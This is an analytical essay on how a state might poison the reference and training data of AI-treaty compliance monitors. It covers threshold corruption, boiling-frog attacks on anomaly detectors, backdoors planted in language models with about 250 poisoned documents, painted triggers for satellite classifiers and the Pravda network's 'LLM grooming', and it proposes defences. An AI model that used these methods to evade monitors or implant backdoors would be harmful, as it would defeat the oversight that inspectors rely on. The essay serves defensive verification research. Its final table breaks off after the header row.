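Whether a positive control exposes a silent failure depends on which kind of training the inspectors choose for it.

| Fault in the reference data | Undisguised training flagged | Closest hidden run flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Idling only in the windows that set the threshold | 0.17% | 0% |
| 18 training windows among those that set the threshold | At least 99.66% | 0% |
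| 50 training windows among those that teach the model | 0% of full training, 100% of LoRA | Zero only after 1,000 windows |

Testing the monitor on undisguised training exposes the accidental fault at once, but it doesn't expose the 18 added windows. Undisguised training scores further from declared work than the hidden run does, and the raised threshold lies between the two scores. An inspector who relied on this test would see a monitor that caught nearly all known training and raised no false alarms about honest operators.

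The experiment was small. Kimpson trained one model with 168 million weights on one chip. He took the added windows from his own runs, and an operator who chose them to do the most damage might need fewer. The tests also left out LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that worked best in the other power studies. The recordings of text generation used to test for false alarms produced none, but they lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could still be as high as six an hour.

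### Detectors that retrain on recent data

The idea of shifting what a monitor treats as normal is much older than Kimpson's study. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested it on an anomaly detector, using traffic data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many measurements by a few common patterns. Each week it learned which links' traffic normally rose and fell together, and the next week it flagged traffic that did not fit.

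The attacker wanted to flood part of the network with traffic. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of such floods. The attacker then added irregular junk traffic along the intended route for one week. Raising average traffic there by 4% doubled the miss rate. Raising it by 10% increased the miss rate to 24%, because the detector had learned to treat large swings on that route as normal.

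Adding junk traffic gradually worked better still. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%. The total increase was only about 16%, if each increase built on the one before. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the same trade-off, in which the attacker takes moderately more time but needs much less junk traffic. Researchers call this gradual method the boiling-frog attack, after the frog that supposedly does not notice slowly heating water.

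Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort such an attack needs. Their detector averages the data points it has accepted to find a centre, and flags any new point further from the centre than a radius r. An attacker adds points just inside the edge, and each one drags the centre a little towards the activity that the attacker wants to hide. To move the centre by D radii, starting from n points, the attacker needs at least

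n × (e^D − 1) points if the detector keeps all its data, or

n × D points if it keeps only n points at a time.

For a detector with 1,000 points, this gives:

| Shift of the centre, in radii | Points needed, all data kept | Points needed, rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all the data is much safer, because the old points reduce how far each new one can move the detector's centre, but the detector then adapts poorly to legitimate change. A data centre replaces its chips and changes its software every few years, so a monitor that never discarded old data would eventually raise false alarms about legitimate work.

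The attacker's share of the data matters even more. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the new points and honest sources supply the others, the expected shift in a rolling window can never exceed

ν ÷ (1 − ν) radii,

however long the attack lasts. At 5% the limit is 0.05 radii, at 50% it is 1, and at 90% it is 9. A hacker who sends data to somebody else's network may control a few percent. A host state that supplies all the readings from its own site has a share of 100%, for which there is no limit.

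Kloft and Laskov also show that a detector can limit an attacker by stopping learning when false alarms increase, since a shifted centre leaves some honest points outside the radius. That protection would be weak at a site where one operator controls all the activity, because the operator could gradually shift its permitted work in the same direction as the centre.

Later researchers extended poisoning to more capable models. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied it to a standard classification method and assumed that the attacker knows the training data. The paper calls this assumption generally unrealistic, but a host state that supplied the data would know it. The evidence on neural networks is more encouraging for inspectors. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that detectors for industrial control systems that retrain on new data could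 be poisoned, but seemed more robust than models in other fields. Physical equipment may restrict an attacker, because poisoned readings must still be plausible for the plant.

### 250 documents in a language model

A monitor that reads declarations and maintenance logs would probably be a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

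The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and then produced gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. At the 0.1% share from one earlier experiment, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens for this model.

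The share of corrupted data does matter for Kimpson's threshold, so doubling the clean recordings would double the number of training windows that an operator had to add. An inspectorate could therefore protect an alarm threshold by collecting more clean data, but should not expect this to protect a language model against a backdoor.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, so the result does not show that 250 documents can implant any judgement a state likes. A monitor that answered a declaration with gibberish would also be failing obviously. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In a third test, closer to what a cheating state would want, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

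In that test too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the added clean data consisted of harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests the model was trained to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore does not show whether 250 poisoned examples would outweigh 10,000 correct judgements on the same kind of case.

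All of these behaviours also needed the trigger. To make a monitor accept every understated chip count, a state would have to train it to misjudge the counts even without the trigger, or put the trigger in every false declaration, where inspectors might notice the repetition. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

Backdoors may also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the switch to German slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether backdoors survive full safety training, and they consider earlier findings on this inconclusive. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found signs that gibberish backdoors survive later fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors persist more often in larger models, but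 they had not inserted theirs during initial training. For image classifiers, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that fine-tuning on a small amount of trusted data greatly weakened backdoors, even when the defender did not know how the attacker had poisoned the data.

### Triggers in satellite images

The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the first backdoor experiments on models that classify satellite images. The experimenters added a trigger to some pictures from a land-use dataset and a road-quality dataset, mislabeled them, and trained a standard neural network on the altered and genuine pictures together. The survey concludes that such attacks seriously threaten this kind of classifier.

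An analyst looking through the training images might notice a visible trigger. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) proposes a less conspicuous one. Wavelets separate an image into coarse shapes and fine detail. The method discards the trigger's fine detail and blends the rest into the picture, so the result looks unaltered.

The experiments involved editing image files. A host state normally cannot edit pictures from a foreign satellite, but it can paint roofs. Suppose it paints the same pattern on several dozen real warehouses, which the inspectorate correctly labels as warehouses and adds to its training data. The model might learn to associate the pattern with warehouses, and the state could then paint it on a data centre. The state would need no false labels and no access to the files. This is less certain to work than the laboratory attacks, because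 the pattern has to stay recognisable despite changes in light, weather and camera angle, and because the model can already identify those buildings as warehouses from other features, so it may not learn to rely on the pattern.

### Votes, filters and frozen data

In one defence with a mathematical guarantee, the inspectorate divides its training data into separate slices, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote of their classifications. A poisoned recording can affect only the model trained on its slice. Suppose 100,000 recordings are divided into 101 slices, and 90 models classify a new reading as AI training while 11 classify it as permitted work. An attacker would have to change 40 votes to reverse the decision, so 39 poisoned recordings cannot do it, whatever they contain.

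The guarantee covers tampering with only 0.04% of the data. A host that supplies thousands of recordings could put a bad one in every slice. Giving each site its own slice would be better. A state that controlled 30 of 101 sites could then change at most 30 votes, however much data it falsified, and the models would still vote 60 to 41 for training. This would reduce accuracy, since each model would learn from about 1% of the data and may recognise other sites poorly.

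The same idea would help with an alarm threshold. Inspectors could record on five days, calculate a threshold for each day, and use the median. An operator who corrupted one or two of the recordings could not push the median above the highest threshold from the uncorrupted recordings.

Filtering out unusual data before training is simpler, but it causes more false alarms when nobody is cheating. In Kimpson's case, inspectors could discard the highest-scoring 5% of the windows before setting the threshold, which would remove the 18 training windows almost exactly. If nobody had tampered with the recordings, however, the same rule would raise the false-alarm rate per window from 5% to nearly 10%. An operator who knew the rule could defeat it by adding about 37 windows, or three minutes of training, instead of 18.

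Inspectors might instead screen the recordings with a classifier trained elsewhere. Kimpson tried two, built from Gargiulo and Kulp's data. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also classified every recording of the chip reading prompts as training. The other flagged almost none of the prompt-reading recordings but missed the closest hidden run completely.

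*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) introduced a network detector based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values without deleting them. Data filters and robust methods work best against crude poisoning. When experimenters tested each message's effect on a spam filter before letting the filter learn from it, they rejected every message in an attack meant to ruin the filter generally, but only 7% to 25% of the messages in attacks meant to block one particular future email.

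Freezing the reference data stops gradual poisoning, because the monitor no longer learns from anything the operator does later. The inspectorate can publish a hash of the data so that both sides can detect changes. But if the operator trained during the recording, the frozen data already contain the poison, and the hash won't reveal it. Frozen data also go out of date. In one of Kimpson's checks, a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of text generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same recording. He therefore recommends recording over several sessions, but each session gives the operator another chance to poison the data.

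### Witnessed recordings and harder controls

Kimpson concludes that inspectors must control how the recording is made and ensure that the operator cannot train a model during it. This is manageable for three kinds of work on one chip, but a data centre that serves dozens of models would need recordings of each. He did not measure how the effort grows.

For positive controls, he recommends training that resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden work might. Using the run that shared the chip with inference as a control would have exposed the 18 added windows immediately, because the monitor's detection rate on that run had fallen to zero. Inspectors would also need several kinds of control, because the monitor that missed full training still caught all LoRA training.

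To choose such controls, inspectors have to guess which disguises an operator would use, and Kimpson's method was supposed to make that guessing unnecessary. Inspectors also have to keep the controls secret, or the operator could corrupt the data so that the monitor still detects those particular runs. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the monitor would pass every control that did not contain the trigger.

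## Whether a state could shape a monitor's training data over years

The boiling-frog attack on a network detector took three weeks. An AI treaty could last for decades, and a host state that expected to cheat in 2040 could start preparing the inspectorate's training data in 2030. Nobody has run a poisoning experiment that long, and there is no known case of a state trying this against a treaty monitor. The plan would work only if

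- the inspectorate trains its monitoring model on data the host state supplied or could influence
- the state can guess roughly how the model will use the data
- the effect survives mixing with other data, filtering, retraining and changes of model
- the state can still exploit the effect when it finally wants to cheat
- nobody exposes the effort in the meantime.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the plan would have a 17% chance of working (0.7⁵). At 90% each, it would have a 59% chance. These figures are invented, and the real chances depend heavily on which kind of model the state attacks.

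### Eighty sites out of a thousand

Suppose the inspectorate monitors 1,000 data centres, 80 of them in the host state, and each supplies 100 recordings of permitted work. If the inspectorate trains one worldwide model on all the recordings, the host state influences 8% of the training data. If the inspectorate learns a separate baseline for each site from that site's recordings, as in Kimpson's method, the host state influences all the data used for its sites' baselines.

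The table compares three attacks on the two designs.

| Attack | Worldwide model | Baseline for one site |
|---|---|---|
| Overstate by 10% the power that declared work needs | Expected power of a 100-megawatt site rises by 0.8 megawatts | It rises by 10 megawatts |
| Raise an alarm threshold set for 5% false alarms | Replace 5,000 of the state's 8,000 recordings with training | Replace 5 of 100 |
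| Gradually drag the centre of a detector with a rolling window | At most 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.087 radii | No limit |

An error of 0.8 megawatts is smaller than the standard error of the electricity balance calculated earlier. Ten megawatts is enough for a threshold training run in 290 days. The second row assumes that the training recordings score higher than any honest ones, and that the monitor's threshold fails once they make up 5% of the data, as it did in Kimpson's experiment. Corrupting five recordings might take half a minute. To corrupt 5,000, the state would have to train during more than 60% of all the recordings it supplied.

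Diluting poisoned data with clean data does not protect every kind of model. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to implant a backdoor, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. If each of the state's 80 sites files one declaration a month, the state could submit 250 poisoned declarations in just over three months.

The 8% is also an average, and the state may supply a much larger share of the examples that matter. If its data centres use a domestic chip that only ten sites elsewhere have, it supplies 80 of the 90 sets of recordings for that chip. The limit on how far it can shift the centre of a detector for that chip then rises from 0.087 radii to 8 radii.

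The share of web text that comes from state media also varies by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched large collections of training text for pages from state media, including independent public broadcasters, in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. These pages made up 0.19% of the English text crawled in mid-2025 but 17.8% of the Uyghur text. Government-controlled outlets produced more than half of the Uyghur state-media pages.

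A state's share of the training data can also grow because other contributors withdraw. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the final jump mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. In the treaty example, if half of the 920 other sites stopped sharing recordings to protect commercial secrets, the host state's share would rise from 8% to nearly 15%.

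Site baselines are therefore much more exposed to tampering, but inspectors have good reason to want them because data centres differ in their chips, cooling and software. A worldwide model has to tolerate all that variety, which leaves more room to hide a violation. Kimpson describes a compromise proposed by Baker and colleagues, in which the inspectorate records permitted work on its own hardware. The recordings would have to match what the same work looks like on the operator's chips, and Kimpson did not test whether they do. He compares the reference data to the template in warhead verification, which is a weapon that inspectors compare others against. The hard problem there is proving that the template is genuine.

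### The Pravda network and chatbots

The nearest real case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of its sites. Researchers suspect that the articles are meant to influence AI models. The group that coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic wrote only of a "potential intent" in its Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

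In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much lower rates. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each in several sessions in Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these cited it to support the claim. The citations appeared in answers about narrow claims, such as that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia.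 No answers about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked cited a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Their own sample was small, and they could not rule out a campaign that deliberately targets data voids.

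Later tests support the idea that topic matters a great deal. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers, though many of those answers included a warning or rebuttal. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. These figures do not show that the problem has grown since 2025, because the questions were chosen to be difficult.

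The German broadcaster NDR found that the network had published more than 800,000 articles in German over three years, but chatbots cited it for only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from a different, EU-sanctioned Russian outlet. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of the answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread its claims, while 52% rejected them.

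The data void explanation is less reassuring for an inspectorate than for ordinary chatbot users, who seldom ask about obscure claims. A monitoring model that searches open records would mostly look up things like the cooling units at a provincial data centre, and the host state may be the only party that has published anything about them.

However, these audits provide little evidence about training data. They mainly measured what chatbots repeat or cite after searching the web, and even the NewsGuard summary refers to "retrieved data". An operator can stop that kind of influence by blocking a website, without retraining the model.

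### Getting into the data and guessing its use

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use as raw material for training data, began saving many more pages from the main Pravda domain in November 2024. The English-language site had been growing since 2023, and the network had made its pages easy to collect by giving web crawlers a directory of them. The pages' presence in the archive does not mean that a developer kept them or that they changed a model.

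The Pravda network cannot make developers use its text. A host state would have a stronger position, because the treaty would require it to send data that the inspectorate could hardly ignore. To influence open records, such as local news and online encyclopaedias, the state would have to rely on the network's methods. These can work, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains among Wikipedia's sources.

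Any monitor that looks for departures from normal has to learn what is normal and set an alarm threshold. An operator can therefore make AI training look normal, or permitted work look wasteful, without knowing in 2030 what software the inspectorate will use in 2040. The state may also have examined the software before allowing it on its sites.

### Surviving filters and new models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a government can influence a model through its training text. The researchers compared the Chinese part of a public training collection with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% did.

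They then gave an open language model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This experiment did not test dilution, because the articles were not mixed with a large amount of other new text. Commercial models provide indirect evidence about dilution. When Waight and colleagues gave these models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often. The models had therefore probably trained on state media text despite whatever filtering their developers used.

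Filtering by source is difficult once a text has spread. Only 12% of the matching Chinese documents came from a known government or news website, so a blocklist of such sites would have missed most of them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a developer's attempt to filter Russian state propaganda by topic as well. The developer reasoned that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so even ordinary Russian web pages on some topics mostly repeat the official position. Site recordings pose another problem, because an inspectorate that discarded everything the host state supplied might have no baseline left.

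The inspectorate can remove a backdoor by training a new model on clean data, because the backdoor is stored in the old model's weights. But a false record stays in the archive, so each new model learns it again, much as the false Soviet whaling figures distorted successive population assessments. Waight and colleagues repeated several of their tests on newer commercial models and the main findings held, though those models had probably also trained on newer state media.

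Waight and colleagues measured how favourably models write about governments. Their results do not show that a state can hide a violation from a monitor, which would require a particular error about a particular activity. They believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. China wrote the articles for human readers, so the results are weak evidence about what a state could do if it tried to influence a model.

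### Waiting for years without being exposed

Poisoned data help a state only while the monitor still depends on them. Kimpson found that the pattern of text generation stayed stable over five days of recording, and the monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows, but nobody has measured whether the pattern stays stable for five years. Even if it does, operators replace their chips every few years, and the inspectorate then needs a new baseline.

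Replacing a site's baseline recording removes the earlier poisoned data, but it also gives the operator another chance to corrupt the recording. A state that wants to defeat a site baseline can therefore wait until it has decided to cheat, then corrupt the next recording. Poisoning data years ahead is mainly useful against worldwide models and shared archives, which keep data for longer.

A long campaign is harder to keep secret. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from 2023 to 2026 about projects of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One plan was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and edit at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents show intent, which the volume of Pravda articles could not establish, but they do not show that the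 plan worked. A web host blocked three imitation encyclopaedias that Bloomberg linked to the same effort.

Suppose five people at each corrupted site know about the scheme, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of revealing it. Over ten years at 80 sites, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. With only one corrupted site, it is about 5%. The 0.1% rate is invented, and people in a repressive state may keep quiet for longer, as Soviet whaling crews did. A leak would also have to reach somebody willing to act on it.

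### Why a patient state might succeed

A long campaign against open records could be very cheap. Writing 200,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The state would spend more on hosting the pages and making them look independent, but still far less than a large data centre costs. It could start before deciding whether to cheat, and stop at any time.

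A state may need only a small amount of data to plant a backdoor in a language model or to shift the alarm threshold at one site. Governments can also keep up a deception for decades and through several changes of leadership, as the Soviet Union did with its whaling figures.

The state might not need to falsify anything. It could run its declared work inefficiently for years and then secretly improve its software. Until then, every reading would be genuine, and an inspector who suspected a plan would find only poor engineering. Raising utilisation at the 100-megawatt site from 40% to 50% would free a fifth of its chips, which could complete a threshold training run in about 116 days.

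### Why the plan might fail

That inefficiency is expensive if the state has to maintain it. Over five years, the site would forgo

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 10% × 158 million seconds = 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations,

which is 16 threshold training runs given up to hide one. An operator who knew that the inspectorate recorded only for an hour or two could be inefficient for just that long, at almost no cost. A continuous record is therefore much more expensive to shape than an occasional one.

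Real facilities also have to remain consistent with satellite images, suppliers' records and electricity meters for the whole period. Changing what a building physically does is much more expensive than adding a false page to the web, which costs almost nothing. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, even a single disguised run needed 93% more computing.

Old archives limit what the state can achieve with imagery. Foreign companies hold satellite pictures from long before any AI treaty, and the state cannot change what those pictures show. If half of a worldwide model's training images predate the campaign, the state's 8% share falls to 4%. Archives do not help with power recordings of a new chip, because there are none until somebody starts using the chip. Data from other states dilute the campaign further, unless the host state's allies join in.

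The state would also be poisoning data for a model it had never seen, and without a copy of the monitor it could not test whether the poisoning worked. It might not learn that it had failed until inspectors arrived. A cheating state would probably prefer a method it could test beforehand, such as replaying sensor readings or corrupting a site recording shortly before the violation. A decade-long attack on a worldwide model therefore looks like a poor choice for most states, whereas a short attack on a site baseline is already practical on one chip in a laboratory.

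### Testing it

Researchers do not know how many false examples would make a monitor misclassify a declaration without anyone noticing, how long the effect would persist after retraining, or whether any government has tried to corrupt another government's monitoring data this way.

A multi-year exercise with a mock monitor could answer part of this. A red team, hired to act as the cheating state, would run two of 25 machines, the same 8% share as in the example. For three years it would supply recordings and documents while the inspectors retrained the monitor, replaced some chips and switched to at least one new kind of model without warning. The inspectors would not know which machines the red team had, or whether one existed. At the end, the red team would hide training runs on its machines.

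The organisers would score those runs with the monitor and with a copy trained without the red team's data. If the clean copy missed 5% of runs and the poisoned monitor missed 20%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive, would require about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.15² = 57

hidden runs. They should repeat the comparison with site baselines, because the two designs may fail in different ways.

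Researchers could run smaller trials first. Both the false and the true Soviet whaling figures are now available, so they could train a model on the false ones and measure how much correct data it takes to undo the error. They could also poison one archive and train several generations of language models on it. A successful attack in any of these trials would show that the design was unsafe. A failed attack would be weaker evidence of safety, because a state could assign hundreds of people to the task and keep trying for a decade.

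## Keeping host-supplied and independent data apart

An inspectorate has to use data from the state it inspects, because nobody else knows what work the operator has given its chips. But it can record which data came from that state and limit their influence on its findings. If a model blends a declaration, a meter reading and a satellite picture into one score, inspectors cannot tell which source produced it, so they have to start separating the data before anyone trains the model.

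### A scale of sources

The table ranks sources by how hard it would be for the host state to falsify them, from easiest to hardest.

| Source | Inputs at the 100-megawatt site | What the host state would have to do | Who else could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and documents | Chip counts, job logs, maintenance records, bills from a domestic utility | Write something false | Someone forging the host's papers |
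| Host-run instruments | Chip telemetry, the operator's own power and cooling meters | Change the software or the calibration | An intruder in the operator's network |
| Jointly used sealed instruments | The external power meter and cameras, if both sides use them | Defeat the seals and signing keys, or change what the instrument measures | Whoever built or maintains the instrument |
| Inspectors' own measurements | The same meter and cameras if only the inspectorate uses them, chip counts during visits, re-runs of declared work | Tamper with the equipment, or stage what inspectors will find | The inspectorate |
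| Data from outside the host state | Satellite images, foreign suppliers' sales records | Change what is on the ground, or corrupt the supplier | The supplier, or a government behind it |

The host state has fewer opportunities to tamper with the data towards the bottom of the table, but other parties have more. For example, the host has almost no way to tamper with a satellite picture from a rival's intelligence service, which the rival controls completely.

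The trustworthiness of reference data depends on how they were recorded. If the operator records them alone, they are no more trustworthy than its telemetry, but if inspectors control the chips during the recording, they are almost as trustworthy as the inspectors' own measurements. A calculated figure should rank no higher than its least trustworthy input. For example, a reassuring electricity balance that relies on the operator's statement of how much power its work needs deserves no more trust than that statement.

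### How the IAEA shares equipment

The standard nuclear safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting system and to avoid duplicating it. The agency therefore shares some instruments with operators and national authorities, especially in automated plants that need expensive detectors. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) lists the drawbacks of sharing. An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs and can see its data may find the instrument easier to defeat, and other governments may doubt that the agency's conclusions are independent.

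They describe strict conditions. A deputy director general has to approve every arrangement, and specialists have to look for weaknesses in the equipment as the two sides will use it. The instrument stays under seal, and the operator cannot open it without the IAEA present, even when it breaks down. Only the IAEA installs software updates. It also withholds readings until the operator has filed its declaration, because an operator who saw them first could adjust the declaration to exploit measurement error.

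The agency assumes an opponent who knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make exact replacements for any enclosure they damage. Partners often ask why the agency does not trust them, and Tolk and Zendel reply that in many cases this trust would let the partners alter the equipment or the data. The agency may use readings from an operator's ordinary instruments to check consistency, but it needs further assurance that the readings are authentic before giving them more weight.

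These arrangements burden operators. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) note in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* that authentication requires direct physical and electronic access for IAEA staff and severely limits access for others.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary still has separate rules for shared equipment, which the agency authorises only for specified uses. If someone has compromised a component critical to an instrument's security, the agency cannot base conclusions on that instrument's data. When a seal or camera shows an anomaly, inspectors ultimately resolve it by verifying the nuclear material itself.

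The glossary also describes software that compares an operator's declared events with those that safeguards instruments recorded. When the two match, the software notifies the operator, who may then take a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding shut a canister of used fuel. An AI treaty could adopt a similar rule, allowing an operator to start a large training run only after the declared and measured chip counts agree.

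### What the image-review software learns from

The IAEA's software for reviewing surveillance is trained on pictures taken inside the facilities the agency monitors. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version that finds casks of used fuel in images from 23 cameras at five nuclear facilities. The team labelled 2,384 images by hand and trained the model on about 1,900 of them. It scored 92.9% on another 475, using a measure that combines the share of casks it found with the share of its detections that were correct. The test images were picked at random from the same collection, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a sixth facility.

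*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that looks for casks moving from storage ponds to dry storage at Canadian-designed CANDU reactors. It marks the movements in the review program and can fill in a draft list of events, which an inspector then interprets.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a related tool. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026) explains that the tool trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest by adding a small classifier to an existing vision model. Euratom's inspectors do the training. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the number of events needing close manual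 review from 700 in six months to 11. The centre, which developed the tool, says it still spots everything that matters.

Since the inspectorates run the cameras and train the models, a host state would probably have to stage scenes to corrupt the training data. But each camera's small classifier resembles a site baseline, because it learns only from one operator's premises. Rechecking some of the discarded events would be a weak defence. If the tool had wrongly discarded one of the 689, inspectors who rechecked 69 would have a 10% chance of finding it. Staging a few cask movements as positive controls would test the model more directly.

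At the IAEA, people still make the decisions, and a group of staff evaluates all the relevant information for each state. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 outside experts, concludes that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". It treats flawed training data mainly as a problem of quality and bias, but an AI inspectorate would also have to expect deliberate corruption.

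### Proposed rules for training

The following rules are proposals for an AI inspectorate, not established treaty practice:

- Record the source of every item, including who produced it, who could have changed it, who labelled it and whether inspectors were present.
- Freeze each version of the training data and have both sides sign its hash. If a defector reveals years later that one site's recordings were false, the inspectorate can remove them, retrain the model and re-score old readings.
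- Witness the recording of reference data, since 90 seconds of hidden training was enough to corrupt Kimpson's monitor. Inspectors should choose the day and the chips, and supply the work.
- Retrain the model with each source left out, and compare the results.

Suppose twelve states supply recordings. Under the last rule, the inspectorate would train one model on all the recordings and twelve more, each leaving out a different state's recordings. It would then test all thirteen on the same 200 hidden training runs, which it had carried out on its own chips.

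The full model catches 180 of the runs. The model without one particular state's recordings catches 192, including 14 that the full model missed, but misses two that the full model caught. If that state's recordings made no real difference, each of these 16 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least 14 would favour leaving the state out is

(120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁶ = 0.21%.

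With twelve states to compare, the chance that at least one honest state would look this suspicious is at most 12 × 0.21%, or about 2.5%.

This would justify examining the state's recordings but not accusing it, since unusual chips could make the model more tolerant even if the recordings are honest. The inspectorate should also test leaving out an equally large random sample of the other states' recordings, to see how much of the change comes from having less data. Rahman and Tajdari similarly left out one chip model at a time, but to test whether their detector would work on new hardware.

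States that poison the data together could defeat this test. If two allies each submit 250 documents with the same trigger, leaving out either one still leaves enough for a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted. The inspectorate should therefore also leave out likely partners together. Even then, it would notice the backdoor only if its tests contained the trigger. Retraining a large language model thirteen times would take a lot of compute, although retraining a random forest takes little.

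The test does not work for a site baseline, because nothing remains once the host's recordings are removed. The inspectorate could instead leave out one recording session at a time and see whether the alarm threshold falls sharply.

### Two scores for every site

Once the monitor is in use, the inspectorate would calculate two scores for each site, one from independently collected data only and one from all the data. It would investigate if either score was too high, and would treat a large gap between them as a finding that needs explaining. Host data could raise an alarm but could not cancel one without other evidence. This procedure is also a proposal, though it resembles the IAEA's practice of resolving anomalies by checking the material.

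Suppose the meter at the 100-megawatt site detects a rhythm that might come from training. From the independent data, the inspectorate estimates a 30% probability of a hidden training run, above its 20% threshold for investigating. The operator's chip telemetry shows only inference. Honest sites produce such telemetry 95% of the time, while a site with a hidden run would produce it only 5% of the time if the operator had not tampered with it.

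A model that treats the telemetry as accurate starts with odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 and multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.95. The odds fall to 0.023 and the probability to 2.2%, so the alarm disappears.

But an operator with a hidden run has every reason to falsify its telemetry. If it does so with probability f, the chance of reassuring telemetry from a cheating site is

f + (1 − f) × 0.05.

The table shows how the 30% should change for different values of f.

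| Chance that a cheat falsifies telemetry (f) | Probability of a hidden run after reassuring telemetry | After incriminating telemetry |
|---|---|---|
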